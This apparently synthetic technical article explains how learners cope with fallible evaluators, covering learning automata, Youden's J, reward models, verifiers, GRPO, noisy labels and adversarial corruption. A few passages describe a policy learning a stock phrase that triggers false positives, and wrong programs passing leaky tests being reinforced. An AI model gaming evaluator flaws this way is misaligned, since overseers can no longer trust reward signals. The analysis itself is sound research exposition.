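# Learning from fallible evaluators: what happens when the teacher errs or changes its standards

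## What a learner assumes about its evaluator

In learning from evaluative feedback, a learner tries something and then receives a judgement of how good the attempt was. The judgement does not include the right choice, so the learner has to find it by trying alternatives and comparing the judgements they receive. Psychologists wrote the first mathematical models of this process to describe how animals and people learn, and from the 1960s control engineers studied it as a way for machines to improve while in use. Developers now use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

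An evaluator is anyone or anything that supplies the judgements, such as a person, a set of software tests or another model. A policy is the learner's current way of choosing among actions or answers. Every evaluator in practical use makes mistakes. Some mistakes only slow the learner down, while others change what it learns, and the difference depends largely on assumptions already present in the early theory of the subject.

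### A student and a teacher who sometimes errs

Narendra and Thathachar's survey *Learning Automata* (1974) gives the classic picture, in which a teacher asks a student a question with a fixed list of possible answers. The student picks one, and the teacher replies "right" or "wrong". The reply is partly random, so any answer, correct or not, can get either response. The student can still learn because the correct answer gets "wrong" least often.

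The student begins with no idea which answer is correct and gives each the same probability. It chooses one at random, hears the teacher's reply, and adjusts the probabilities. A reply of "right" makes the chosen answer more likely next time and the others less likely; "wrong" does the reverse. The student then repeats the process with the new probabilities. The many rules for setting the size of each adjustment differ in how quickly and how surely the student settles on the best answer. Narendra and Thathachar call a device that improves in this way a learning automaton. In place of a teacher, it has what they call a random environment, which can be anything that responds to its actions.

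For each answer *i*, the penalty probability *c*ᵢ is the chance that the teacher calls it wrong. The student does not know these probabilities. If they stay the same over time, the environment is stationary. Suppose there are three answers with penalty probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. A student who picks answers uniformly at random is told "wrong" half the time, the average of the three. The best a student can do is always give the first answer, which the teacher still calls wrong one time in five. The average penalty at step *n* is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*n*)*c*ᵢ over all answers, where *p*ᵢ(*n*) is the student's current probability of giving answer *i*. Learning means bringing that sum down towards the smallest *c*ᵢ.

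### Consistency, ranking and stationarity

Describing a student's teacher as reliable on the whole combines three assumptions, any of which can fail without the others.

Consistency means that the teacher's errors are independent draws. If the teacher marks a correct answer wrong once, that doesn't affect its next reply, so a student who keeps asking will see the mistakes average out. A misprint in an answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time, so asking again reveals nothing new. Software tests tend to err like the misprint. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of the test suites that grade programs written by language models, treats the suites' errors as persistent and specific to each task, and contrasts them with the random corruption that robustness studies usually assume.

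Ranking means that the correct answer has the lowest penalty probability. A teacher can meet this condition even if it calls the correct answer wrong 60% of the time, provided that it penalises every other answer more often. But a teacher that penalises the correct answer only 10% of the time fails the condition if it penalises some wrong answer 5% of the time, because its replies then favour the wrong answer. The mathematics of learning automata has no notion of correctness. Narendra and Thathachar define an optimal automaton as one that ends up choosing the action with the smallest penalty probability, and only the analogy with a student and teacher equates that action with the correct answer. If the ranking assumption fails, an optimal automaton settles on the wrong answer that the teacher penalises least.

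A persistent error can also be a ranking error. If a wrong program passes the tests every time, its penalty probability is 0, so a correct program can at best tie with it.

An evaluator's ranking can also be reversed when nothing else is wrong with it. *Parameter Learning from Stochastic Teachers and Stochastic Compulsive Liars*, by Raghunath, Oommen and Kuipers, studies a learner that searches for an unknown point on a line and gets a hint after each guess about which way to move. The hint is correct with a fixed probability *p*. The paper calls the environment informative when *p* is above one half and deceptive when it is below. Its search method finds the point in both cases, without knowing in advance which one applies. The method relies on the order of points on a line, which makes hints about different stretches constrain one another. A learner choosing from an unordered list of answers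 has no comparable check.

Stationarity means that the penalty probabilities never change. A teacher violates it by marking more harshly in the afternoon, or by gradually changing their idea of a good essay over the term. Such a change, or drift, may leave the ranking the same, as when a harsher mood raises every penalty probability together. Drift does change the ranking when the teacher's standard moves towards a different answer. In 1974 Narendra and Thathachar could report only a few specialised results on nonstationary environments and thought the problem looked difficult.

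None of this requires an infallible teacher. An infallible teacher is the special case in which the correct answer has penalty probability 0 and every other answer has penalty probability 1, so a single trial of each answer would identify the correct one. *Stochastic Learning Automata* (Ünsal, 1998), a chapter on using these methods for control, concentrates on the nearby case in which one answer has penalty probability 0 and the rest may have any value. The general model allows random mistakes about every answer, including the correct one. Classical learning theory therefore assumed that the teacher's error probabilities were fixed and correctly ordered, but not that they were zero.

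The perfect teacher does appear in the neighbouring field of tutoring software, where designers usually assume that the program has complete knowledge of the subject. Oommen and Hashem's *Learning Automata Based Intelligent Tutorial-like System* (2009) explicitly drops that assumption. Its teacher is unsure of the material and learns how to teach while the system runs. Its students are simulated automata, which can also learn from one another. Oommen and Hashem's follow-up on how to represent the subject matter, *Modeling a Domain in a Tutorial-like System Using Learning Automata* (2010), makes later chapters harder by narrowing the range of penalty probabilities across the possible answers. In some environments, halving the range made learning more than 60% harder for students of normal ability, while fast learners seemed unaffected. However, the teacher in these systems is fallible in a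 limited sense. Oommen and Hashem define the answer to a question as the choice with the highest reward probability, so the ranking assumption holds by definition, and the experiments vary how clearly the best answer stands out.

### True reward, observed reward and J

Work on language models usually describes an evaluator by its error rates. The true reward of an answer is the score it would get from a judgement free of error, and the observed reward is the score the evaluator actually gives. In the simplest case both are either 1 or 0. A false positive is then a bad answer that the evaluator accepts, and a false negative is a good answer that it rejects. Here is an invented evaluator at work on 100 good and 100 bad answers:

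| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good answers | 85 | 15 (false negatives) |
| 100 bad answers | 25 (false positives) | 75 |

The evaluator accepts 85% of the good answers and 25% of the bad ones. The difference, 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, is Youden's index, or J. It also equals 1 minus the two error rates, 1 − 0.15 − 0.25. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use J to summarize a noisy evaluator in a single number. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that accepts a larger share of the bad answers than of the good ones.

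In the table, the teacher penalizes good answers 15% of the time and bad answers 75% of the time, and J is the difference between these probabilities, 0.60. Assuming that J is positive is therefore the ranking assumption for a world with only two classes of answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write the same relation in terms of reward. As long as errors depend only on whether an answer is truly good, the average observed reward equals the false-positive rate plus J times the true reward. Here a bad answer earns 0.25 on average and a good one 0.85. Every answer gets the 0.25, so only the remaining 0.60 helps the student tell good answers from bad.

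Unlike J, accuracy depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose the question is hard and the policy produces 10 good answers and 190 bad ones. An evaluator that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but its J is 0 and nobody could learn anything from it. The evaluator in the table is about 76% accurate on the same answers, and some 47 or 48 of the 56 it accepts are bad. But its J is still 0.60, so a good answer has a much better chance of reward than a bad one.

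The designer partly chooses what counts as the true reward. If only the final answer to a mathematics problem matters, a correct answer counts as good however the model reached it. If the reasoning must also be valid, a correct answer reached through faulty steps becomes a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out. The same evaluator therefore has a different J under each definition.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

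J measures how often an evaluator errs on each class of answer, but not which answers it gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, and much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is truly good or bad. Such errors are usually simulated by flipping verdicts with a fixed probability. A systematic error depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as its format or a particular word. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and it will do so whenever a model writes the number that way.

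The distinction between random and systematic errors matters because a policy changes during training. The policy cannot learn to provoke or avoid random errors, because they don't depend on anything it can change in its answers, so the error rates stay the same. With systematic errors, it can learn to avoid a format that the checker wrongly rejects, or it may learn to produce whatever triggers a false positive. Gupta and Joshi specify that a systematic false positive is exploitable provided that the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

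Suppose that the 25 bad answers the evaluator accepted in the table all open with the same stock phrase, and that the evaluator accepts any answer that opens with it. Before training, J is 0.60. If the policy then learns to begin every answer with the phrase, the evaluator accepts all of them, good and bad, and J falls to 0. The evaluator is still stationary by the definition above, because it gives each particular answer the same verdict as before. J fell because the policy's answers changed. J can therefore fall during training because the evaluator drifts or because the policy changes, and measuring J before training cannot rule out either.

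### Reward models and verifiers

Most examples now come from two kinds of training. In one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements reach the model indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers to the same prompt and use these to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Finally, the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model towards higher scores. The reward model is trained using the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)), where *r* is the score. Equal scores mean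 an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The formula allows for inconsistent raters, whose occasional slips should mostly shrink the gaps between scores. A preference that raters share, say for long answers, is a bigger problem because the reward model scores it as if it were quality. A finished reward model also normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring an answer repeatedly does not average out its mistakes.

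Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, an automatic checker that typically gives an answer 1 or 0. It suits mathematics and programming, where there is something definite to check. Gupta and Joshi distinguish answer checkers, which extract the final answer and compare it with a key, from execution-based checkers, which run a program against tests or pass a proof to proof-checking software. Where neither works, developers use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. It may have a reference answer or only a rubric, a list of criteria. A judge model's standard usually comes from written instructions, whereas a reward model's comes from the choices people made.

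A common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to one question, and the evaluator scores each. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The advantage is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

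Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, that answer and the two correct ones all get +1.29, so the mistake rewards a wrong answer as much as a correct one and reduces the credit for the correct ones. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct answers, the rejected answer gets −0.38 and the other correct answer's advantage rises to +2.65. When all eight answers receive the same verdict, whether rightly or wrongly, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing.

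GRPO only compares answers within a group, so an evaluator's generosity does not favour the bad answers if it applies equally to all of them. Gupta and Joshi note that subtracting the group average removes the constant part of the observed reward and leaves the part multiplied by J. Their calculation assumes that the evaluator's errors depend only on the true reward. But if a faulty program passes a leaky test suite of the kind that *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines, it will pass whenever the policy writes it again. Each time it appears in a group with answers that fail, it gets a positive advantage, and training makes the policy more likely to write it again.

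## Theory: an evaluator that errs at a fixed rate

The simplest fallible evaluator to analyse makes only random errors, at fixed rates. Even when it favours the right answer, some learners never fully commit to that answer, and others occasionally become certain of a wrong one. Which of these happens depends on how the learner responds to the verdict "wrong".

### Two rules for updating a policy

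Suppose a student has just given answer *i*, one of *r* possible answers. Under both of the classic rules, the reply "right" moves the probability of that answer a fixed fraction *a* of the way towards 1:

*p*ᵢ becomes *p*ᵢ + *a*(1 − *p*ᵢ), and every other *p*ⱼ becomes (1 − *a*)*p*ⱼ.

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the step size. Under the linear reward-penalty rule, the reply "wrong" makes the student scale every probability down by a fraction *b* and share out the amount this frees among the answers it did not give:

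*p*ᵢ becomes (1 − *b*)*p*ᵢ, and every other *p*ⱼ becomes (1 − *b*)*p*ⱼ + *b*/(*r* − 1).

Under the linear reward-inaction rule, the student leaves its probabilities unchanged when told "wrong". *Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) treats this as the case *b* = 0 of the same equations. Setting *b* equal to *a* gives the symmetric reward-penalty rule. If there are two equally likely answers and the step is 0.1, praise for the first answer raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.55 under either rule. Criticism lowers it to 0.45 under symmetric reward-penalty and leaves it at 0.5 under reward-inaction.

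Psychologists had a reason to consider a rule that ignores all criticism, though it looks wasteful. *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers* (Norman, 1968) describes experiments in which animals chose between two responses and could not correct a mistake. The animals ended up choosing the more frequently rewarded response a very high proportion of the time, and researchers suspected that going unrewarded had little or no effect on them. Engineers later arrived at the same rule independently.

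Narendra and Thathachar grade learners by the average penalty they receive in the long run. A learner is expedient if this average is lower than it would be from choosing at random, and optimal if it equals the smallest penalty probability. A learner is ε-optimal if, for any margin ε above zero, some choice of step size brings the average within ε of that minimum. Reward-penalty is expedient and reward-inaction is ε-optimal, so ignoring penalties improves the final result. Early papers wrongly reported that reward-inaction was fully optimal.

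### How errors slow reward-inaction

Take two answers and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their reward probabilities, the chances that the teacher calls them right. Each *d* is 1 minus the corresponding penalty probability *c*. Under reward-inaction, only two events change the student's probability of giving the first answer. With probability *p*₁*d*₁ the student gives the first answer and hears "right", which raises *p*₁ by *a* · *p*₂. With probability *p*₂*d*₂ it gives the second answer and hears "right", which lowers *p*₁ by *a* · *p*₁. The expected change in *p*₁ is therefore

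*p*₁*d*₁ · *a* · *p*₂ − *p*₂*d*₂ · *a* · *p*₁ = *a* · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · (*d*₁ − *d*₂).

If the first answer is good and the second is bad, *d*₁ is the rate at which the evaluator accepts good answers and *d*₂ is its false-positive rate, so the bracket equals J. The product *p*₁ · *p*₂ is largest when the student is equally likely to give either answer, and it shrinks towards zero as the probability of one answer approaches 1.

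Suppose the evaluator accepts the good answer 80% of the time and the bad one 30% of the time, so J is 0.5. If the student starts out equally likely to give either answer and learns with a step of 0.1, the probability of the good answer rises on the first trial by an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. With a perfect evaluator, J is 1 and the average rise is 0.025, so the student with the fallible evaluator starts learning at half the speed.

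*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) studies the same rule as a way to divide a fund between two traders of unknown skill. It shows that the rule's average path is close to an S-shaped curve, along which the odds on the better option grow exponentially at a rate proportional to *a* · J. With a step of 0.1, the student on this path reaches a 95% probability of the good answer after about 59 trials, compared with about 29 under a perfect teacher.

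This speed depends only on J, the difference between the acceptance rates. An evaluator that rejects half of the good answers and never accepts a bad one teaches at the same average speed as one that accepts every good answer and half of the bad ones, because both have a J of 0.5. Rad and colleagues' analysis of language-model training, which a later section covers, also depends on J.

### Where symmetric reward-penalty settles

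A student that also responds to criticism learns faster at first. Under symmetric reward-penalty, *p*₁ rises by *a* · *p*₂ if the teacher praises the first answer or criticises the second. It falls by *a* · *p*₁ if the teacher criticises the first or praises the second. Weighting these changes by their probabilities and cancelling terms gives an expected change of

*a* · (*p*₂*c*₂ − *p*₁*c*₁).

With the same evaluator, *c*₁ is 0.2 and *c*₂ is 0.7. At even odds and a step of 0.1, the first expected rise is 0.025, twice what reward-inaction achieves. But this progress stops while the student is still giving both answers. The expected change is zero when *p*₁*c*₁ equals *p*₂*c*₂, which happens at

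*p*₁ = *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) = 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

Once the student mostly gives the good answer, many of the criticisms it receives are mistaken, and each mistaken criticism pushes it away from that answer. When the probability of the good answer is 0.78, the effect of these mistaken criticisms exactly balances the effect of the deserved criticisms of the bad answer.

The student's probability keeps moving around its long-run average of 0.78. Narendra and Thathachar report that a designer can make these fluctuations as small as desired by adjusting the rule's parameters. A smaller step does not raise the average, because *a* does not appear in the formula. The average could reach 1 only if *c*₁ were zero, meaning the evaluator never rejected the good answer.

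*Multiaction Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean* (Oommen and Thathachar, 1985) shows that, with any number of answers, the student's long-run average probability of giving each one is inversely proportional to its penalty probability, *c*ᵢ. The average penalty is then the harmonic mean of the penalty probabilities, which is never larger than the ordinary mean that a random guesser would receive. In the two-answer example it is about 0.31, compared with 0.45 for guessing and 0.2 for always giving the good answer. With more answers, the student can fall much further short of always giving the best one. In the paper's five-answer example, the best answer has a penalty probability of 0.2 and the others range from 0.4 to 0.85, and the student gives the best answer only about two times in five. But a student that never settles on one answer has an advantage when the evaluator's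 standards change, because it keeps trying every answer.

### Locking onto the wrong answer

Reward-inaction has the opposite weakness. A student that becomes certain of an answer never tries another, and because it ignores criticism, no reply from the teacher can change its choice. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state. Every answer has one, including the bad answers, and *Solving Two Person Zero Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information* (2021) notes that a student can sometimes enter one after relatively few trials.

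A student with a large step of 0.5, starting from even odds with the evaluator above, has just under a 1% chance of giving the bad answer three times in a row and hearing "right" each time. These three false positives would cut its probability of giving the good answer from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and then about 0.06. A single accepted good answer would bring the probability back above 0.5, but the student would then give the good answer only about one time in 16, and every further false positive would halve that probability. The probability can shrink so quickly that the student never gives the good answer again.

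When J is positive, the expected value of *p*₁ rises on every trial, but Narendra and Thathachar point out that it need not approach 1. If 90% of students become certain of the good answer and 10% of the bad one, the average levels off at 0.9, even though no student is at 0.9. Several researchers had earlier inferred optimality from the average alone, reasoning that because it keeps rising and cannot exceed 1, it must approach 1.

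Norman aimed to give the first proof that wrong lock-on becomes rare when the step is small, and derived upper and lower bounds on its probability. He also proved that, for a given step and starting point, the risk depends only on the ratio of the two reward probabilities. Evaluators with the same J can therefore have very different risks. The table applies his bounds to a student starting from even odds. His bounds do not cover the first row, which follows from a result by Lamberton and colleagues.

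| Accepts good answer | Accepts bad answer | J | Risk of wrong lock-on, step 0.5 | Risk of wrong lock-on, step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | none | none |
| 60% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.3–5% | under 0.0001% |
| 80% | 30% | 0.5 | 8–15% | under 0.02% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 17–22% | 0.03–0.2% |

For this kind of learner, false positives are more dangerous than false negatives because they move the student in the wrong direction, whereas a false negative only wastes a trial. The student in the first row gets no praise for half of its good answers, but it never gets praise for a bad one, so its probability of giving the good answer can never fall.

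Cutting the step from 0.5 to 0.1 makes learning about five times slower, but in the 80% and 30% case it reduces the risk from roughly one in ten to less than one in 5,000. The step size appears in an exponent in Norman's formulas, so halving a small step roughly squares the upper bound on the risk. Lamberton and colleagues prove that with a fixed step the risk never reaches zero as long as the evaluator sometimes accepts the bad answer, so reward-inaction is ε-optimal but not optimal.

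Suppose a weak evaluator accepts the good answer 55% of the time and the bad one 45% of the time, so that J is only 0.1. At a step of 0.1, Norman's bounds give an 11–13% risk that the student locks on to the bad answer. Reducing that risk below 0.02% requires a step of about 0.022. The smaller J and the smaller step both reduce the average progress per trial, so although J is only five times smaller, reaching 95% at the same risk takes around 1,300 trials instead of about 60. If J is zero because the evaluator accepts both answers equally often, the student still becomes certain of one of them, and the chance that it settles on the good one equals the probability with which it started.

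The designer can remove the risk by shrinking the step as learning goes on. Lamberton and colleagues prove that a step of 1/(*n* + 1) on trial *n* never leads to the wrong answer when J is positive, whatever the acceptance rates. Steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√*n*, can still lead to it. However, learning with the 1/(*n* + 1) step is slow. On the average path with a J of 0.5, the remaining probability of a bad answer falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials.

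*How fast is the bandit?* shows that larger steps speed this up while still shrinking in proportion to 1/*n*. If the steps are too large, the risk of failure returns. The safe limit on step size in Lamberton and colleagues' result depends on how often the evaluator accepts the bad answer, which the student does not know. *How fast is the bandit?* also finds that progress becomes very slow when the two reward probabilities are close, and describes this as more or less the standard situation in practice.

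### Searching a line with a teacher who may lie

If J is negative, both kinds of student come to favour the bad answer. With two unrelated answers, they cannot discover the mistake, because an evaluator that accepts the good answer 30% of the time and the bad one 80% of the time gives the same pattern of replies as a sound evaluator would if the answers were swapped.

In the stochastic point location problem, the learner has such knowledge because the possible answers lie on a line. In *Stochastic Searching on the Line and Its Applications to Parameter Learning*, Oommen considers a learner looking for an unknown point between 0 and 1. After each guess the learner hears "higher" or "lower", and each hint is correct with a fixed probability above one half. Oommen divides the line into *N* equal steps, and the learner moves its guess one step in the direction of each hint.

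The guess never stops moving, but it spends most of its time near the target. If 70% of hints are correct, the guess is, in the long run, about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as likely to be at any given position as at the next one further from the target. A finer grid brings the average guess closer to the target. With the target at 0.9123 and 70% of hints correct, the long-run average was 0.747 with four steps, 0.886 with 16, and within half a percent of the target with 32. If 30% of hints are correct, the ratio is less than 1 and the same procedure moves the guess towards the ends of the line.

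The search method of Raghunath and colleagues works with either kind of teacher. In each round it divides the current interval into three equal parts and runs a separate reward-inaction learner in each. The learner chooses the left or right half of its part and guesses a random point in that half. It counts the reply as a reward if it chose the left half and the teacher replies "lower", or if it chose the right half and the teacher replies "higher", and it ignores all other replies. Suppose a part lies entirely to the left of the target and the teacher is right 90% of the time. Choosing the right half then earns a reward 90% of the time, and choosing the left half 10% of the time. The difference, 0.8, plays the role of J, and the learner settles on the right half.

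In the experiments, each learner made 250 guesses per round and then reported "left", "right" or, if it had not settled, "inside". The three reports can combine in 27 ways, but only seven are consistent with a single target on a line. For example, "right, inside, left" means the target is in the middle part, so the algorithm discards the other two. "Left, left, right" is impossible because a target cannot be both left of the first part and right of the third.

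A deceptive teacher reverses the reports, which turns most of the consistent combinations into impossible ones. The exceptions are "left, left, left" and "right, right, right", which remain consistent because each becomes the other. To avoid this ambiguity, the algorithm searches from −1 to 2 in the first round instead of from 0 to 1, so the target must be in the middle part. With an informative teacher, the first learner should report "right" and the third "left". If they report the reverse, the algorithm classifies the teacher as deceptive and swaps rewards and penalties in all later rounds.

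In one run the target was 0.9123 and 10% of the hints were correct. The first round produced "left, left, right", which showed that the teacher was wrong more often than right, and ten more rounds narrowed the search to between 0.906 and 0.915. The search converged almost identically when 10% of the hints were correct and when 80% were. Reversing the hints of a teacher who is right 10% of the time makes them right 90% of the time. Teachers whose accuracy was close to 50% were harder to learn from. At 35% the search needed 25 rounds to reach 0.906, and with the settings tested it converged consistently only when accuracy was below 40% or above 60%.

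The learner already knows the correct answers for points on the added stretches of line, so it can use them to test the teacher. The method applies the test results to the real search by assuming that the teacher's error rate is the same everywhere and stays the same afterwards. A teacher who answered honestly about points outside the original interval and lied about points inside it would pass the test and then mislead the learner. Corrections that adjust a model's loss or gradient for the evaluator's errors, covered in a later section, also depend on how well the measured error rates apply to the answers seen in training.

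### Learning from randomly flipped labels

Random errors do similar harm when the learner does not choose actions. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) study a learner that must find the rule behind a set of labelled examples. They imagine a new customs official learning to recognise smugglers from thorough searches, some of which reach the wrong conclusion. Each label is independently wrong with probability η, which is below one half.

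Since some labels are wrong, even the correct rule will not fit all of them. Angluin and Laird's learner picks the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only when a label is wrong, which is a share η of the time. Now take a rule that misclassifies a share *w* of cases. It disagrees with the label when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. The total is

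*w*(1 − η) + (1 − *w*)η = η + *w*(1 − 2η).

The two rules' rates of disagreement with the labels therefore differ by *w*(1 − 2η). Without label errors, a rule that is wrong in 10% of cases disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the correct rule disagrees with none. If 40% of labels are wrong, the figures are 42% and 40%, so the learner has to detect a difference of two percentage points instead of ten. The number of examples needed to tell two frequencies apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, which here means it grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

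| Share of labels flipped (η) | 1 − 2η | Examples needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | about 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | about 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | about 6 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

An evaluator that flips its verdicts at rate η accepts good answers with probability 1 − η and bad ones with probability η, so its J is 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed therefore grows as 1/J². Reward-inaction's needs grew at roughly this rate when J fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the student had to keep the same risk of locking on to a wrong answer.

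The learner does not need to know η in advance. Angluin and Laird give a procedure that starts with a guess of 1/4 as the upper limit on η and checks it against the disagreement rate of the best rule found. If the limit appears too low, the procedure raises it to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on towards one half, drawing more examples each time. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

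The best-fitting rule can be hard to find even with enough examples. Angluin and Laird prove that, even for rules that only require certain features to be present together, deciding whether any rule disagrees with at most a given number of examples is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a practical time. For a broader family of logical rules, they avoid this search with an efficient method that tests each component of a rule separately.

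### Why the error rate has to be fixed

All of these results assume independent errors at fixed rates. Because the rates are fixed, the evaluator keeps favoring the right answer as the learner changes its behavior or moves from test questions to real ones.

An average error rate below one half does not guarantee that a learner will find the correct rule. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, both of which the correct rule labels positive. The rare kind makes up 10% of cases and gets the wrong label 60% of the time, while the common kind gets the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that labels only the common kind positive disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that looks for the fewest disagreements will choose the second rule, and more examples will make that choice more certain.

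Far fewer errors are enough to prevent accurate learning if an adversary can choose them. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li in which an adversary sometimes controls both the example and its label. If the adversary controls 10% of the examples, then for a wide range of problems no algorithm can guarantee a rule that is wrong in fewer than 10% of cases. With independent flips at a fixed rate, that accuracy is possible even when 40% of the labels are wrong.

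## Theory: errors that follow behaviour and standards that change

With enough data, a learner can average out random errors, but more data does not help when errors occur wherever they do the most harm.

### Errors that an adversary places

Kearns and Li prove the limit mentioned at the end of the previous section in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. If an adversary who knows the correct rule supplies each example with probability η, a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε), no matter how many examples it sees or how long it computes. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10%, for example, requires η to be below 1/11, or about 9%.

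The proof uses two rules that the adversary can make look identical. For example, suppose a trainee examiner studies sample answers marked good or bad. Under rule A, answers with a diagram are good and answers with a footnote are bad. Rule B is the reverse. Both rules accept plain answers, which make up nine-tenths of the uncorrupted good samples, and reject blank pages, which make up nine-tenths of the uncorrupted bad samples. The remaining tenth of each group has diagrams or footnotes, depending on the rule.

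If rule A is correct, the adversary uses one sample in eleven to put footnotes among the good answers and diagrams among the bad ones, and it does the opposite if rule B is correct. Either way, 9/11 of the samples marked good are plain, 1/11 have a diagram and 1/11 have a footnote. The trainee can therefore only guess which rule is correct, and if it guesses wrong, it misjudges a tenth of the good answers and a tenth of the bad ones.

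The trainee can halve the expected error to 5%, whichever rule is correct, by tossing a coin to decide each diagram and footnote. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves this halving in general, with an error approaching ½ · η/(1 − η). Earlier work had shown that no learner can do better. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) puts the tolerable rate of malicious errors at 2ε/(1 + 2ε), about 17% for an error of 10%, which matches the limit for learners that may toss coins.

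In these results the adversary invents the examples as well as the labels. An evaluator usually controls only the verdict, because the learner writes the answers. For this case, Blanc also shows that if an adversary can flip a chosen share η of the labels, the best possible guarantee is an error of 2η for a learner that must commit to a fixed rule and η for one that may randomise.

The factor of two arises because the adversary can concentrate its errors. Suppose one question makes up 20% of the data and the adversary may flip 10% of all labels. It can flip half the labels on that question, leaving them evenly split, so the learner has no evidence about the correct verdict. If the same number of errors had been spread at random over all the data, about 90% of the labels on that question would have been right, and a majority vote would have given the correct verdict.

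Kearns and Li also find that learners tolerate less error when they see only good examples. If the rule to be learned requires particular values for some of *n* yes-or-no features, a learner shown only good examples can tolerate a malicious error rate of less than ε/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.5% for 20 features and an error ε of 10%. The ε/(1 + ε) limit then applies even to random label errors, at least if the learner does not know their exact rate. A system trained only on answers that an evaluator has approved is in a similar position.

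### Corrupted rewards and early mistakes

A learner that chooses its own actions is also vulnerable to early errors, because they affect what it tries later. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees the reward only for the one it picked. The rewards come from fixed distributions, but an adversary can alter some of them. The total corruption, *C*, is the sum, over all trials, of the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward. Regret is the reward the learner loses by not always taking the best action.

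One standard method tries every action in turn and permanently drops any whose average reward falls clearly below another's. If the best action beats the next by Δ on average, the method needs on the order of log(*T*)/Δ² tries of each action to find the best one in a run of *T* trials. An adversary who corrupts only the first log(*T*) or so trials can make the learner drop the best action, and the learner then loses at least Δ on every remaining trial. Methods built for wholly adversarial rewards avoid this failure, but *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes that their guarantees are often much weaker when the rewards are uncorrupted.

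Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination method side by side. A fast copy handles most trials. Each slower copy acts on a small random share of them, so it is exposed to only a small share of the corruption. When a slower copy drops an action, the faster ones drop it too. Regret grows in proportion to *C*, and the method does not need the value of *C* in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that a learner with the best possible regret on honest rewards cannot avoid regret that grows roughly this fast.

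Researchers have since extended the model in many ways, including to learners that only see comparisons between pairs of actions, as *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) recounts. When rewards depend on *d* measured features, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) bounds the learner's loss at about *d*√*T* + *d*^(3/2)*C*, ignoring logarithms, so corruption adds to the ordinary loss from learning rather than multiplying it. Some loss is unavoidable, since *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves that, once *C* and *T* are large enough, every policy can be made to lose at least a sixteenth of the smaller of √*T* and √(*C*/Δ).

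The harm an adversary can do depends on whether it sees the learner's action before changing the rewards. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the adversary fixes the changes before seeing the action. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) calls this weak corruption, and calls it strong if the adversary sees the action first. An evaluator normally reads an answer before judging it, so its errors can be strong corruption. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that if a learner does well on uncorrupted rewards but does not know *C*, strong corruption totalling only about √*T* can force it into regret proportional to *T*. In a million trials, that much corruption is on the order of a thousand corrupted verdicts.

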